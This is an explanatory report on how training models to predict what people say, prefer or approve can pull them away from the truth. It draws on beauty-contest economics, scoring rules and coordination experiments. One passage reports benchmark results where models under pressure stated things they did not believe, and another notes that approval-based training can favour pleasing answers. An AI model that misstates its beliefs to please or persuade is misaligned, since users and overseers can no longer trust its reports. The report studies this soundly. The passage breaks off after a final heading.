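# When predicting what others believe diverges from tracking what is true

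## What is the difference between predicting a belief and predicting a fact?

A prediction can concern a fact, such as how much an animal weighs, or what people believe about that fact. The two tasks often have the same answer, because people are often right. The answers differ when people are wrong, or when each person is guessing what the others will say. The difference matters for language models, the AI systems that learn to write by predicting text, because most of the text they learn from records what people have said.

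In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investing to a newspaper contest in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. A reader who wants to win sets her own taste aside and picks the faces she thinks the other readers will pick. The others reason the same way, so she also has to consider what they expect the average choice to be.

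At a livestock show in Plymouth, by contrast, visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) analysed 787 of the entry cards, and *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) used Galton's own worksheets to correct small errors in the printed figures. The corrected figures put both the ox's weight and the mean guess at 1,197 lb, and the median guess at 1,208 lb. The ox's actual weight determined who won, so other people's guesses were useful to an entrant mainly as evidence about that weight.

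Suppose the organisers had lost the scales and paid out for the card nearest the median guess instead. A butcher who was sure the ox weighed 1,197 lb but expected the median to be 1,208 lb would then have done best to write 1,208. He knows as much about the ox as before, but the target has changed. The target is the quantity that a contest or a training process scores predictions against. The weight of the ox is a fact, while each card is a report, which is anything a person or a model says, writes, votes or pays, as distinct from the fact it concerns. If the organisers had used the mean guess, the butcher could still have written 1,197 because the mean matched the weight, so replacing a fact with an opinion does no damage when the opinion is right.

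Shares show the difference better than faces do, because a company eventually earns something or fails to, while there may be no fact about a face's beauty beyond what people think. Keynes imagined an investor who believes that a share's future earnings justify a price of 30, but that the market will value it at 20 in three months. Paying 25 makes sense for an investor who means to keep the share, but one who has to sell in three months would lose 5. Keynes called forecasting an asset's earnings over its life "enterprise" and forecasting the psychology of the market "speculation". He granted that some investors practise enterprise, and thought it made a vast difference to a market whether they predominated. But these investors need more money and can borrow less, because they have to wait while the market disagrees with them.

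### Orders of belief

A first-order belief is a belief about a fact. A second-order belief is a belief about somebody's first-order belief, a third-order belief is a belief about somebody's second-order belief, and so on. Beliefs of the second order and above are called higher-order beliefs.

A driver, Ana, is deciding whether to queue for petrol today. She believes that the town has plenty of petrol (a first-order belief) and that her neighbour Ben thinks so too (second-order). But she also believes that Ben believes that other drivers believe there is a shortage (third-order). If she is right, Ben will fill up today to get in ahead of them, so Ana should go today too. The pumps may then run dry even though every driver knew there was enough petrol to begin with, because nobody was acting on that first-order belief.

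Keynes's "third degree", at which investors anticipate what average opinion expects average opinion to be, is at the same level as Ana's belief about Ben. Moving up a level also changes which evidence is useful. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006) explain in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets* that someone guessing average opinion should rely more on information everybody has seen than someone guessing the fact should.

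### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters who deal in probabilities need a finer score than "nearest guess wins". Weather forecasting supplied one. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a score that a forecaster could not improve by misstating what he thought, and statisticians now call a score with that property a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define it through a penalty. The forecaster announces a probability distribution, the outcome arrives, and the rule assigns a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if announcing her actual belief gives her the lowest penalty she can expect, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives her a higher one. (Some writers flip the sign and speak of rewards. In that version, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction,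 and Estimation*, put it, the forecaster "is encouraged to quote her true belief".)

For a yes-or-no event, let *p* be the probability that the forecaster announces, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)². The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that she gave to whatever did happen. Now suppose that she believes the chance of rain is 0.7. Her expected Brier penalty is

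0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)²

and this is smallest when *p* is 0.7. If she announces 0.7 she expects a penalty of 0.21, and if she shades the figure to 0.9 or to 0.5 she expects 0.25. The log score (with natural logarithms) gives 0.61 for 0.7, 0.76 for 0.9 and 0.69 for 0.5, so it too favours what she believes. Not every reasonable-looking rule does. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *y*, she would expect 0.7 − 0.4*p*, and her best move would be to announce that rain was certain.

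The same arithmetic applies to claims about things other than rain. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that lightning never strikes the same place twice at 0.05, but expects 70 people in 100 to say that the claim is true. If the rule scores her against the answer of one person picked at random, her best announcement is again 0.7, and announcing 0.05 would raise her expected penalty from 0.21 to about 0.63. If the rule scores her against the truth of the claim, her best announcement is 0.05. She is honest in both cases, because she gives her real estimate of the target. A proper scoring rule rewards an honest forecast of whatever it scores, and gives her no incentive in what she says about anything else. A reader who took the 0.7 for the probability that the claim is true would be misreading her forecast.

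The same mathematics applies to fitting a statistical model to data. Minimising the average log score is the standard method of maximum likelihood, and when a model receives some context before each prediction, its best prediction under a strictly proper rule is the distribution of outcomes given that context, as Waghmare and Ziegel set out. Developers also widely use the log score to train language models, according to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024). So we can ask of a language model, as of the forecaster, which outcome its predictions are scored against.

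### The target at each stage of training

The difference changes as training goes on. A model first learns to predict text, and developers then give it further training, called post-training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) divides post-training into fine-tuning on examples, tuning against a learned model of people's preferences, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) against a program that checks the answers. The table adds rewards from a judging model and scores based on later events.

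| Method | What the score compares the output with | Report or fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | The next word in a text | Report |
| Preference tuning | The answer that a rater prefers | Report |
| Verifiable rewards | A reference solution or a program's test | Fact, as far as the reference or test is right |
| Rubric rewards | The verdict of a judging model | Report |
| Forecast scoring | An event that later happens | Fact |

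*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes pretraining on books, web pages, archives and computer code, which together contain hundreds of billions to trillions of word-sized pieces. It is a fact that someone wrote each word, but when the text makes a claim about the world, the model gets the same credit for predicting the words whether the claim is true or false. Fine-tuning gives credit in the same way, but uses texts the developers have chosen.

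A model trained to predict text can still learn facts. People who know chemistry write most chemistry textbooks, and a model that has learned some chemistry will predict their next words better. Since the model predicts each word from the words before it, it can also learn that a textbook and a forum thread continue differently. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) reports that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, repeated common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, but that a prompt asking for accurate answers reduced the problem significantly. In early tests, larger models repeated misconceptions more often than smaller ones did. That trend later reversed with still larger models, according to *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), though changes in post-training over the same years may also have contributed.

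In preference tuning, a human rater compares two candidate answers and picks the one that seems better. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. Both methods train the language model to produce the answer the rater will like best. Because nobody asks it for a probability, its position is closer to that of Keynes's newspaper reader than to that of the weather forecaster. The rater's verdict can still follow the fact closely if the rater knows the subject and has time to check, because such a rater will mostly prefer true answers.

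Verifiable rewards don't depend on a rater's taste. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) defines a version in which a fixed rule compares the model's final answer with a reference solution and returns a number. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical reason for preferring such rewards. Every prompt in that project had an unambiguous check that a program could run, so the developers never had to train a reward model whose errors might overwhelm the training signal. The target here is a fact, but somebody wrote the reference solution, and a test of a computer program covers only the cases its author thought of.

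*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of code samples that a human engineer has labelled correct or incorrect. Each label records what the engineer concluded, but it can easily be mistaken for a fact about the code. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, the labels match both the engineer's beliefs and the facts, so a model could learn to predict either.

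Many tasks have no answer key, so developers have turned to rubrics, which split the quality of an answer into explicit criteria. A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and the developers combine the judgements into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the drawback as a strong dependency on the quality of the verifier. The target is once again a report, now made by a language model.

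Predictions about future events can be scored against what happens instead of against a rater's labels. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark that has language models give probabilities for future events and computes their Brier scores once the outcomes are known. The benchmark uses these scores to evaluate models, but a developer could also use them as a training reward. The outcome is a fact even when the event consists of opinions. For example, who wins an election is a fact about what voters did, but it doesn't show whether they were right about the candidates. Whether a target counts as a report or a fact therefore depends on the question it is used to answer.

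### Accurate, truthful, honest

In this report, a speaker is accurate if what she believes matches the facts, truthful if what she says matches the facts, and honest if what she says matches what she believes.

Suppose Dana's guest asks when the last train leaves. Dana believes it leaves at 11:10, but she tells him 11:40 because she wants him to stay longer. Unknown to her, the timetable has changed, and the train does leave at 11:40. Dana's belief was inaccurate and she was dishonest, but her statement was true. If she had said 11:10, she would have been honest but told him something false. An honest speaker with accurate beliefs always says true things. So if a statement is false, the speaker's belief was wrong or the speaker didn't say what they believed, but we can't tell which from the statement alone.

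For this reason a quiz on facts is a poor test of honesty. Ren and colleagues tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They put each model in a situation that gave it a reason to say something false about a fact, such as drafting a press statement. They then asked about the same fact several times in a neutral way, took a consistent answer as the model's belief, and compared it with the earlier statement. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and if anything less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the relevant result here is that the two measures diverged. One difficulty with the method is that the "belief" is also something the model said when a person asked. If training had taught a model to give answers people approve of, it might give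 them in the neutral setting too.

That difficulty is one reason Evans and colleagues proposed holding AI systems to truthfulness, which an outsider can check against the facts without deciding what a machine believes. They also worried that a standard of honesty alone would favour systems that had come to believe convenient falsehoods. Friedl and colleagues, however, observe that truthfulness may be too much to ask of a system that does not know everything, while such a system can always be honest. The case for truthfulness is strongest when somebody can check the answer. Otherwise, a person who relies on a model needs to know the model's own belief, meaning its best estimate of the fact, not of what people say about it.

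When does the best prediction of what people say, pay for or approve of differ from the truth, so that a model scores better by not stating a truth it has learned? If training has rewarded such predictions, how can developers get the model to report its own belief, or find out what it believes?

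## Why do rational people who are rewarded for agreeing lean away from what they privately know?

The butcher who wrote 1,208 lb on his card was playing for a prize that depended only on what other people wrote. Many real rewards depend on both accuracy and agreement. A financial analyst gains if her forecast comes true, but she may also lose clients if it is far from everyone else's. Morris and Shin (2002) modeled such rewards in *Social Value of Public Information*. Everyone in their model reasons perfectly, yet gives their private knowledge less weight than it merits as evidence.

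### The model

Suppose the livestock show has a very large crowd of entrants, and a board by the gate gives an estimate of the ox's weight. Everyone sees the board and knows that everyone else sees it, so its estimate is a public signal. Each entrant also looks the animal over and forms her own estimate, a private signal that nobody else can see. Each signal equals the true weight plus a random error that is independent of the others. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a precise signal is usually close to the truth.

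Write θ for the true weight, *y* for the figure on the board and *x* for the entrant's private estimate. The board has precision α and each private estimate has precision β. An entrant who only wanted to know the weight would average the two signals in proportion to their precision:

E(θ) = (α*y* + β*x*) / (α + β)

Her payoff, however, has two parts. She loses points for the squared distance between her card and the true weight, and she loses points for the average squared distance between her card and everybody else's. The second part counts for a share *r* of the total and the first for 1 − *r*. This number *r*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the coordination weight. The choice that maximises her expected payoff is

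*a* = (1 − *r*) E(θ) + *r* E(average card)

She can't work out the average card without knowing how the others choose, and they face the same problem. The usual way through is to guess the form of the answer and check that it holds together. Suppose that all the others put a weight *k* on their private estimates and 1 − *k* on the board. Their private errors cancel out across a large crowd, so the average card is *k*θ + (1 − *k*)*y*. Our entrant replaces θ with her own estimate of it, puts the result into the formula for *a*, and collects the terms that contain *x*. Her weight on her private estimate comes to

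(1 − *r* + *rk*) × β / (α + β)

If everybody reasons in this way, her weight must equal theirs. Setting the expression equal to *k* and solving gives *k* = β(1 − *r*) / (α + β(1 − *r*)), and the board gets the rest:

weight on the public signal = α / (α + β(1 − *r*))

The result is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Morris and Shin prove that it is the only equilibrium in this game.

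Comparing the last formula with the one for E(θ) shows that each entrant treats her private estimate as if its precision were only 1 − *r* times its actual value. When the two signals are equally precise, the weight on the board is 0.50 for *r* = 0, 0.67 for *r* = 0.5 and 0.91 for *r* = 0.9. Suppose the board reads 1,100 lb and an entrant's own estimate is 1,200 lb. From these she believes that the ox weighs 1,150 lb, whatever the value of *r*. But she writes 1,150 if only the truth counts, 1,133 if agreement counts for half, and 1,109 if it counts for nine tenths.

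A reader who knew *r*, the two precisions and the figure on the board could work out her private estimate from her card. With *r* = 0.9, he would multiply the card's distance from the board's figure by 11 to get her private estimate's distance from it. This would also multiply any error she made in writing the card by 11, and the factor grows without limit as *r* approaches 1.

### Beliefs about average beliefs

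The entrant leans towards the board because of what she expects other people to believe. She thinks the ox weighs 1,150 lb, and she expects the others' private estimates to average out at the true weight. But the others have also all seen 1,100 on the board, so she expects the average belief to be halfway between the two figures, at 1,125. By the same reasoning, she expects the others, on average, to predict an average belief of 1,112.5. Each further round of predicting what others expect halves the remaining distance to the board's figure.

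Allen and colleagues give the general result. Take the average of everyone's beliefs about the fact, then the average of everyone's beliefs about that average, and so on. The *k*-th of these averages puts a weight of

(β / (α + β))^*k*

on the fact and the remainder on the public signal. If the signals are equally precise, the weight on the fact is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. It eventually shrinks to nothing however good the private evidence is, so long as it isn't perfect. The limit doesn't depend on the bell-shaped errors of this example either. With any distribution of errors, if people start from the same prior beliefs, high enough orders of average belief depend on public information alone.

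Under the law of iterated expectations, a person's best guess of what her own best guess will be tomorrow must equal her best guess today, because otherwise she would already have changed her mind. The law fails for average opinion because the people in the average know different things. Morris and Shin treat this failure as the key to their result. If average opinion obeyed the law, all the higher-order beliefs would equal the first-order belief, and each entrant would write down what she thought the ox weighed.

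The two results fit together exactly. The best choice depends on the average card, which depends on what people expect the average card to be, and so on. Substituting the formula for *a* into itself again and again produces a sum:

*a* = (1 − *r*) [E(θ) + *r* E(average belief) + *r*² E(average belief about the average belief) + …]

So each card is a blend of beliefs of every order, and a higher *r* moves weight from the lower orders to the higher ones. With *r* = 0.5 and equal precision, the orders have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in the blend. The private estimate's share of each order follows the same sequence. Multiplying each weight by the matching share and adding the products gives the private estimate 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the card, which leaves two thirds for the board, as before. With *r* = 0.9, the entrant's own belief about the ox makes up only a tenth of the blend.

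Allen and colleagues use the same arithmetic for an asset sold from one short-term trader to the next, where each trader cares only about the resale price. In the simplest version, today's price is the average expectation of tomorrow's. Three rounds before the asset pays out, a price formed from equally precise signals puts a weight of only 1/8 on what the asset is worth. The price drifts towards the true value as the payout approaches, even if nobody learns anything new. In their full model, traders also learn from past prices, but the price still follows the true value slowly.

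### Why averaging doesn't remove the public error

Adding up all the cards in the large crowd gives

average card = θ + [α / (α + β(1 − *r*))] × (*y* − θ)

Averaging the cards cancels the private errors, because some entrants guessed too high and others too low. The board's error, *y* − θ, pushes every card in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it, however many people take part. This is a shared error, meaning a mistake that many reporters make in the same direction.

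If the ox weighs 1,200 lb and the board shows 1,100 lb, the average card will be 50 lb too low with *r* = 0, 67 lb too low with *r* = 0.5 and 91 lb too low with *r* = 0.9. The 50 lb error occurs even when everyone writes down what they believe, because they have all sensibly taken the same board into account, and rewarding agreement makes the error larger.

If the only goal were to make the crowd's average accurate, people should lean toward their private estimates instead. Morris and Shin calculate that the best weight on each private estimate is then *n*β / (α + *n*β), where *n* is the number of people. For a hundred people, with the board and each private estimate equally precise, that weight is 0.99, compared with 0.50 for someone honestly reporting her own best estimate. Each person should nearly ignore the board because averaging cancels the private errors but not the board's error.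 The 0.99 figure assumes that private errors are independent, and Morris and Shin acknowledge that people's private information often overlaps in real life.

### When more public information makes things worse

In their measure of welfare, Morris and Shin count only how close the cards are to the truth. They set up the payoffs so that whatever one person gains by matching the crowd better, the others lose, and the group as a whole gets nothing from agreeing. The expected squared distance between a card and the truth is

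(α + β(1 − *r*)²) / (α + β(1 − *r*))²

Better private information always reduces this distance, but better public information increases it when α/β is below (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). This can happen only if agreement counts for more than half of the payoff.

Suppose *r* = 0.75 and the expected squared distance from the truth is scaled to equal 1 when there is no board. A board with an eighth of the precision of a private estimate deserves a ninth of the weight as evidence, but in equilibrium people give it a third, and the expected squared distance rises to 1.33. With a board half as precise as a private estimate, the distance is 1 again, and with an equally precise board it is 0.68. A poor public signal can therefore make people less accurate than having none, while a good one makes them more accurate even though they give it too much weight.

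Morris and Shin were thinking of central banks and statistical offices, whose announcements move markets. They mention that Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought noise in the monthly ones was unsettling prices. Some readers took the paper as a general case for official silence, but Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that it was close to the opposite. The expression (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is at most 1/8, at *r* = 0.75, so making the public signal more precise does harm only if that signal has less than an eighth of the precision of one individual's private information. Svensson found this implausible for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private forecaster does. He added that if the two signals are equally precise, people are always better off with the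 public signal than without it.

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in their reply, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted both conclusions. They pointed out that a public signal is better than silence only if its precision is more than 2*r* − 1 times that of a private one, a threshold that approaches equal precision as *r* nears 1. Their main answer was to drop the assumption that all the errors are independent. Suppose that conventional wisdom is wrong about something, and that everyone's private information contains half of the mistake. The central bank has two sources, one that contains the whole mistake and one that is independent of it. It could publish its best estimate from both sources or publish the independent source alone. The combined estimate has half the error variance of the independent source, but it repeats the mistake that people have already absorbed. With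 *r* = 0.5, their formula gives an expected squared distance from the truth of 0.39 if the bank publishes the combined estimate and 0.35 if it publishes only the independent source.

Svensson thought the bank's first source in this example should contain only half of the error, as it would if the bank had averaged many people's private signals. With that change, the combined estimate lowers the figure to 0.20, well below 0.35. So the answer depends on how much of the public source's error is already present in people's private beliefs, which has to be determined case by case.

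The original result also depends on how welfare is measured. Agreement can be valuable to society in itself, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. Michael Woodford showed in 2005 that the result no longer holds in such cases, as Hüning and Meub (2016) recount in *Optimal Public Information Dissemination*. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that the case against disclosure becomes considerably stronger once a central bank can act on its information as well as announce it. These disputes are about what an official body should publish. Svensson used the same equilibrium weights as Morris and Shin, and did not question that people who gain from agreeing will lean too far towards what everyone can see.

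### What people do in the laboratory

Real people may not reason through infinitely many orders of belief. Cornand and Heinemann (2013), in *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information*, tested the model with a two-person version of the game. In each round, the computer paired participants at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450. Both members of a pair saw the same signal, and each also saw a private one. All the signals were within 10 of the hidden number and equally precise. Each participant then chose a number. With *r* = 0.5, for example, participants started the round with 200 points and lost the squared distance between their choice and the hidden number, plus the squared distance between their choice and their partner's. When the two signals are equally precise, the equilibrium weights on them are the same as in the game with a large crowd.

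Cornand and Heinemann (2015), in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information*, list the average weights from the second half of the rounds. The table shows these averages converted to weights on the public signal. The column for two steps of reasoning describes a player who assumes that her partner will simply give his best estimate of the hidden number, and who chooses her own answer accordingly.

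| Coordination weight (*r*) | Equilibrium | Two steps of reasoning | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

People lean towards the public signal, and they lean further as agreement counts for more, but they stop well short of the equilibrium. At *r* = 0.5, the measured weight on the public signal had moved only about a third of the way from 0.50 to the predicted 0.67. The working-paper version of *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) covers 288 participants in 18 sessions and reports no trend towards equilibrium over 20 or 30 rounds at *r* = 0.25 or 0.5. In a questionnaire afterwards, 38% of participants wrote without prompting that the public signal told them more about their partner's decision. But when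 participants stated what they thought their partners believed, their answers showed that they underestimated how much the public signal revealed about it. That error explains part of the shortfall, and reasoning that stops after a step or two seems to explain much of the rest.

Participants varied widely around these averages. At *r* = 0.75, about 22% weighted the two signals equally, as if their partner's choice didn't matter, while about 12% ignored their private signal. This variation affects the dispute over whether a more precise public signal improves welfare. Cornand and Heinemann calculate that it always does in the Morris and Shin model if everybody takes at most two steps of reasoning, and that it also does with the mixture of people they observed. But they warn that if nobody did worse than estimating the fact, a small proportion of players at the full equilibrium would be enough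 to make a more precise public signal harmful again.

The results above come from games in which the public and private signals were equally precise. In *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015) varied the precision of the public signal with 108 participants in Lyon. They also asked each participant to estimate the hidden number, separately from the move in the game, so that they could compare what participants believed with what they played. When the public signal was twice as noisy as the private one (within 20 of the hidden number instead of 10), participants gave it a weight of 0.36 in their estimates, while a perfect reasoner would have given it about 0.10. In the game with *r* = 0.85, they gave it 0.61, above the equilibrium weight of 0.41. When the public signal was twice as precise as the private one, participants gave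 it too little weight both in the estimate (0.72 instead of 0.90) and in the game (0.86 instead of 0.98).

When public information is poor, people rely on it more than the theory predicts, apparently because they misjudge how precise it is. This is also when relying on it does the most damage. The reward for agreeing still had an effect at every level of precision, since participants gave the public signal more weight in the game than in their own estimates. In *Double Overreaction in Beauty-Contests With Information Acquisition*, Baeriswyl, Boun My and Cornand (2019) ran a later experiment in which people had to choose what to pay attention to. They again measured a weaker reaction to public information than the theory predicts, and attributed it to inattention as well as limited reasoning.

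### When only agreement counts

At *r* = 1 the payoff no longer depends on the fact, and the best choice is whatever one expects the others to choose. Everyone could write down the figure on the board, or that figure plus 50, or 700 every time. Each of these is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it, so the theory no longer gives a single answer. The table shows 1.00 in its last row because the equilibrium approaches "copy the public signal" as *r* approaches 1. Even at *r* = 1, the participants kept about a quarter of their weight on their private signals, although these could only hinder agreement.

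With so many possible answers, people need something to single one out. The economist Thomas Schelling described how they look for a focal point, an answer that stands out for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, so that each person expects the others to notice it too. Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017), in *The Power of Sunspots*, tested whether an irrelevant public event could provide a focal point. Pairs of participants, drawn from fixed groups of six, chose numbers from 0 to 100 over 80 rounds and lost points only for the distance between their two choices. Without any signals, all six groups settled on 50, typically within three rounds. The middle is an obvious choice, and it also limits how many points a player can lose if the partner picks something else.

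The experimenters then showed both members of each pair the same random message, which was either 0 or 100. The instructions made clear that the message had no effect on anybody's points. All six groups nevertheless came to follow it, choosing 0 when it said 0 and 100 when it said 100. Over the last ten rounds their choices were on average 49.8 away from the midpoint, out of a possible 50. Economists call an irrelevant event that steers behaviour in this way a sunspot. (William Jevons, who brought sunspots into economics in the nineteenth century, believed that they really did affect an agricultural economy.)

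Participants' choices depended heavily on how public the message was. When each participant got a separate message that matched the partner's 62.5% of the time, all six groups stayed at 50. When the messages matched 90.5% of the time, two of the six groups let the messages guide their choices, even though doing so is not an equilibrium. When participants saw both a public and a private message, only five of twelve groups ended up choosing 0 or 100 according to the public message, and four never settled on a common rule.

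In the Morris and Shin model with *r* below 1, the crowd's average moves at least partly with the truth, but in the sunspot experiment the groups agreed almost perfectly on numbers that carried no information. The strength of a consensus is therefore poor evidence of its accuracy unless we know what its members stood to gain by agreeing.

### Copying people because they may be right

People can also come to agree on something false when nobody gains from agreeing. In an information cascade, each person sees what earlier people chose, treats those choices as evidence, and sets her own evidence aside because theirs outweighs it. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, published early models of this in 1992. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025) uses the same basic structure, in which each person forms a belief from the actions of everyone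 before her and then combines it with her own evidence by the ordinary rules of probability.

Suppose that a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that each person has a private clue that is right two times in three. They announce their verdicts one after another, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with her own clue. If the first two people both say "true", the third should say "true" as well, even if her own clue points to "false", because two clues outweigh one. Others can then learn nothing about her clue from her verdict, so everyone after her faces the same choice and should also say "true". The same happens whenever one side gets two verdicts ahead. That side is wrong one time in five, no matter how many people follow, even though pooling the clues of a few dozen people would almost certainly give the right answer.

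Morris and Shin describe the two bodies of theory as complementary. In both, valuable private information fails to reach the public record, but by very different mechanisms. Everyone in the cascade is paid only for being right, so *r* is 0 and each verdict honestly states the speaker's belief. The entrants at the livestock show fill in their cards at the same time without seeing anyone else's, and because *r* is above 0, their cards depart from what they believe.

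The two problems therefore need different remedies. Collecting everyone's verdict before they hear any others prevents a cascade. This would not help at the livestock show, because the entrants already write their cards separately. The organisers would have to change what they pay for. Paying more for accuracy would not stop a cascade, though, because following the first two people in the queue is already the third person's most accurate choice.

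The two mechanisms can also work together. Hüning and Meub study a version of the Morris and Shin game in which some people hear an announcement directly, while the rest act later and learn about it from press reports or from what the first group did. The first group relies on the announcement even more than people do in the original game, because they also want to match those who act later and expect the announcement to guide those people too.

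## When does a model score better by predicting opinion than by predicting fact?

Entrants at the livestock show can make the same mistake because they gain by agreeing or because they copied people who spoke earlier. A model trained on their cards gets the same cards in either case. Its score from predicting opinion depends on how far the cards are from the truth on average, and on whether anything in its input reveals that distance.

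### Fact, shared error and noise

A label is the answer that comes with a training example and that the model has to predict. Write *x* for everything the model sees before it answers, *f*(*x*) for the fact and *y* for the label. When people supply the labels,

*y* = *f*(*x*) + *s* + *e*

where *s* is the shared error and *e* is individual noise, which averages zero whatever the input. The shared error can differ from case to case, so let *b*(*x*) be its expected value given the input.

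Now let the model predict a number *a*. The gap between the label and *a* is the gap between the label and its own expected value, plus the gap between that expected value and *a*. When we square the sum and average it, the cross term vanishes:

expected squared loss = Var(*y* | *x*) + (*f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) − *a*)²

The model's prediction doesn't affect the first term. The second is zero when *a* = *f*(*x*) + *b*(*x*), which is the expected label. So the best prediction differs from the truth by *b*(*x*), the expected shared error. A model that predicted the fact, *f*(*x*), would have an extra expected loss of *b*(*x*)² on that input. Modelling the shared error instead of predicting *f*(*x*) therefore lowers the average loss by the mean of *b*(*x*)² over all inputs.

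At the show where the ox weighs 1,200 lb, the board reads 1,100 lb and agreement counts for half of each entrant's payoff, the cards average 1,133 lb. A model given both the ox's weight and the board's reading scores best by predicting 1,133 lb for each card, which lowers its average squared loss by about 4,400 compared with predicting 1,200 lb. If the model isn't given the reading, and boards at such shows read too high as often as too low, the cards' expected shared error is zero and 1,200 lb is the best prediction.

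A learner can't determine from the labels alone how much of the expected label is fact and how much is error, because only their sum affects the loss. Li and Cai (2026) make this point in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for several supervisors who label the same examples. If we add any quantity to the fact and subtract it from every supervisor's error, all the labels stay the same, so disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not the error they have in common. Li and Cai construct two worlds with identical inputs and labels. A student model trained on the first supervisor's labels is more accurate than that supervisor in one world and less accurate in the other.

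### The cost of a true answer in log loss

Language models usually train on the log score, not on squared error. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that 60% of the people who write about it repeat a misconception while 40% give the true answer. The model is 99% sure of the truth. If it predicts what it believes, it gives the misconception a probability of 0.01, and its expected loss on the next writer's answer is

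−0.6 ln 0.01 − 0.4 ln 0.99 ≈ 2.77 nats

Log loss is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. If the model predicts the writers' 60–40 split instead of the fact, its loss is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.67 nats. The last column of the table scores both predictions against the fact, assuming the model is right about the fact.

| What the model predicts | Probability on the true answer | Loss against the writers | Loss against the fact |
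|---|---|---|---|
| Its own belief | 0.99 | 2.77 | 0.01 |
| The writers' answers | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Nearly all of the 2.77 comes from the writers who repeat the misconception, since the model's loss on each of them is 4.6 nats. If the model were only 90% sure of the truth, its loss from predicting its own belief would be 1.42 nats. So the loss from predicting a belief that most writers reject grows with the model's confidence in it.

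The answer a user sees then depends on how the developer selects it from the probabilities. If the model samples, the user gets the misconception six times in ten, but if it always gives the most likely answer, the user gets the misconception every time. The most likely answer can still be true when most people are wrong, if their errors are different enough. If the mistaken 60% were spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each would have a probability of 0.06, and the true answer, still at 0.40, would be the most likely.

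### When opinion is the better bet

A model scores better by predicting opinion than by predicting fact only if four conditions hold. The target has to be a report, since a correct answer key contains no errors to predict. The errors have to be shared, because independent errors average out. Something in the input has to make them predictable, as the board does. And the model has to be able to learn the errors from its data.

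Li and Cai work out the last condition exactly for a simple kind of student, one that fits a fixed set of features to the labels by least squares. Its squared error is the part of the fact that its features can't express, plus the part of the supervisor's error that they can. In one of their examples, the supervisor has an average squared error of 5 in each of two worlds, but the student's is 3 in the first and 6 in the second, because its features can express the smaller part of the supervisor's error in the first world and the larger part in the second. So we can't infer from a supervisor's accuracy alone how much of its error a student will pick up.

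Predictability from the input matters most for language models, because the input includes the surrounding text. Suppose that two thirds of the writing on the question above comes from forums, where 85% of writers repeat the misconception, and one third from textbooks, where 10% do. The overall rate is still 60%. A model that can't tell the two sources apart predicts 0.60 everywhere and has an average loss of 0.67 nats. A model that can tell them apart predicts 0.85 in a forum and 0.10 in a textbook, which reduces the average loss to 0.39 nats. Training therefore rewards a model for working out what kind of text it is reading, and the same model can predict textbook claims in one place and rumours in another. Its predictions differ between the two sources even though its own belief, that the misconception has a 0.01 probability of being true, stays the same.

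A plain question from a user comes from neither a forum nor a textbook, so the model's answer depends on which kind of text the question resembles and on any further training. The surrounding text still strongly affects recent models. *When Context Misleads* (2026) measured how often models answer correctly when the prompt misleads them. Among Qwen3 models trained only to predict text, the larger ones learned better from ordinary examples in the prompt but were worse at resisting misleading ones. Among the frontier models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol answered correctly 55% of the time and the others between 14% and 45%. A model trained purely on prediction should do badly on this test, because a series of examples that follow a false rule is good evidence that the next one will too. The frontier models' scores suggest that post-training has only partly changed this.

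### Where the comparison with a game fails

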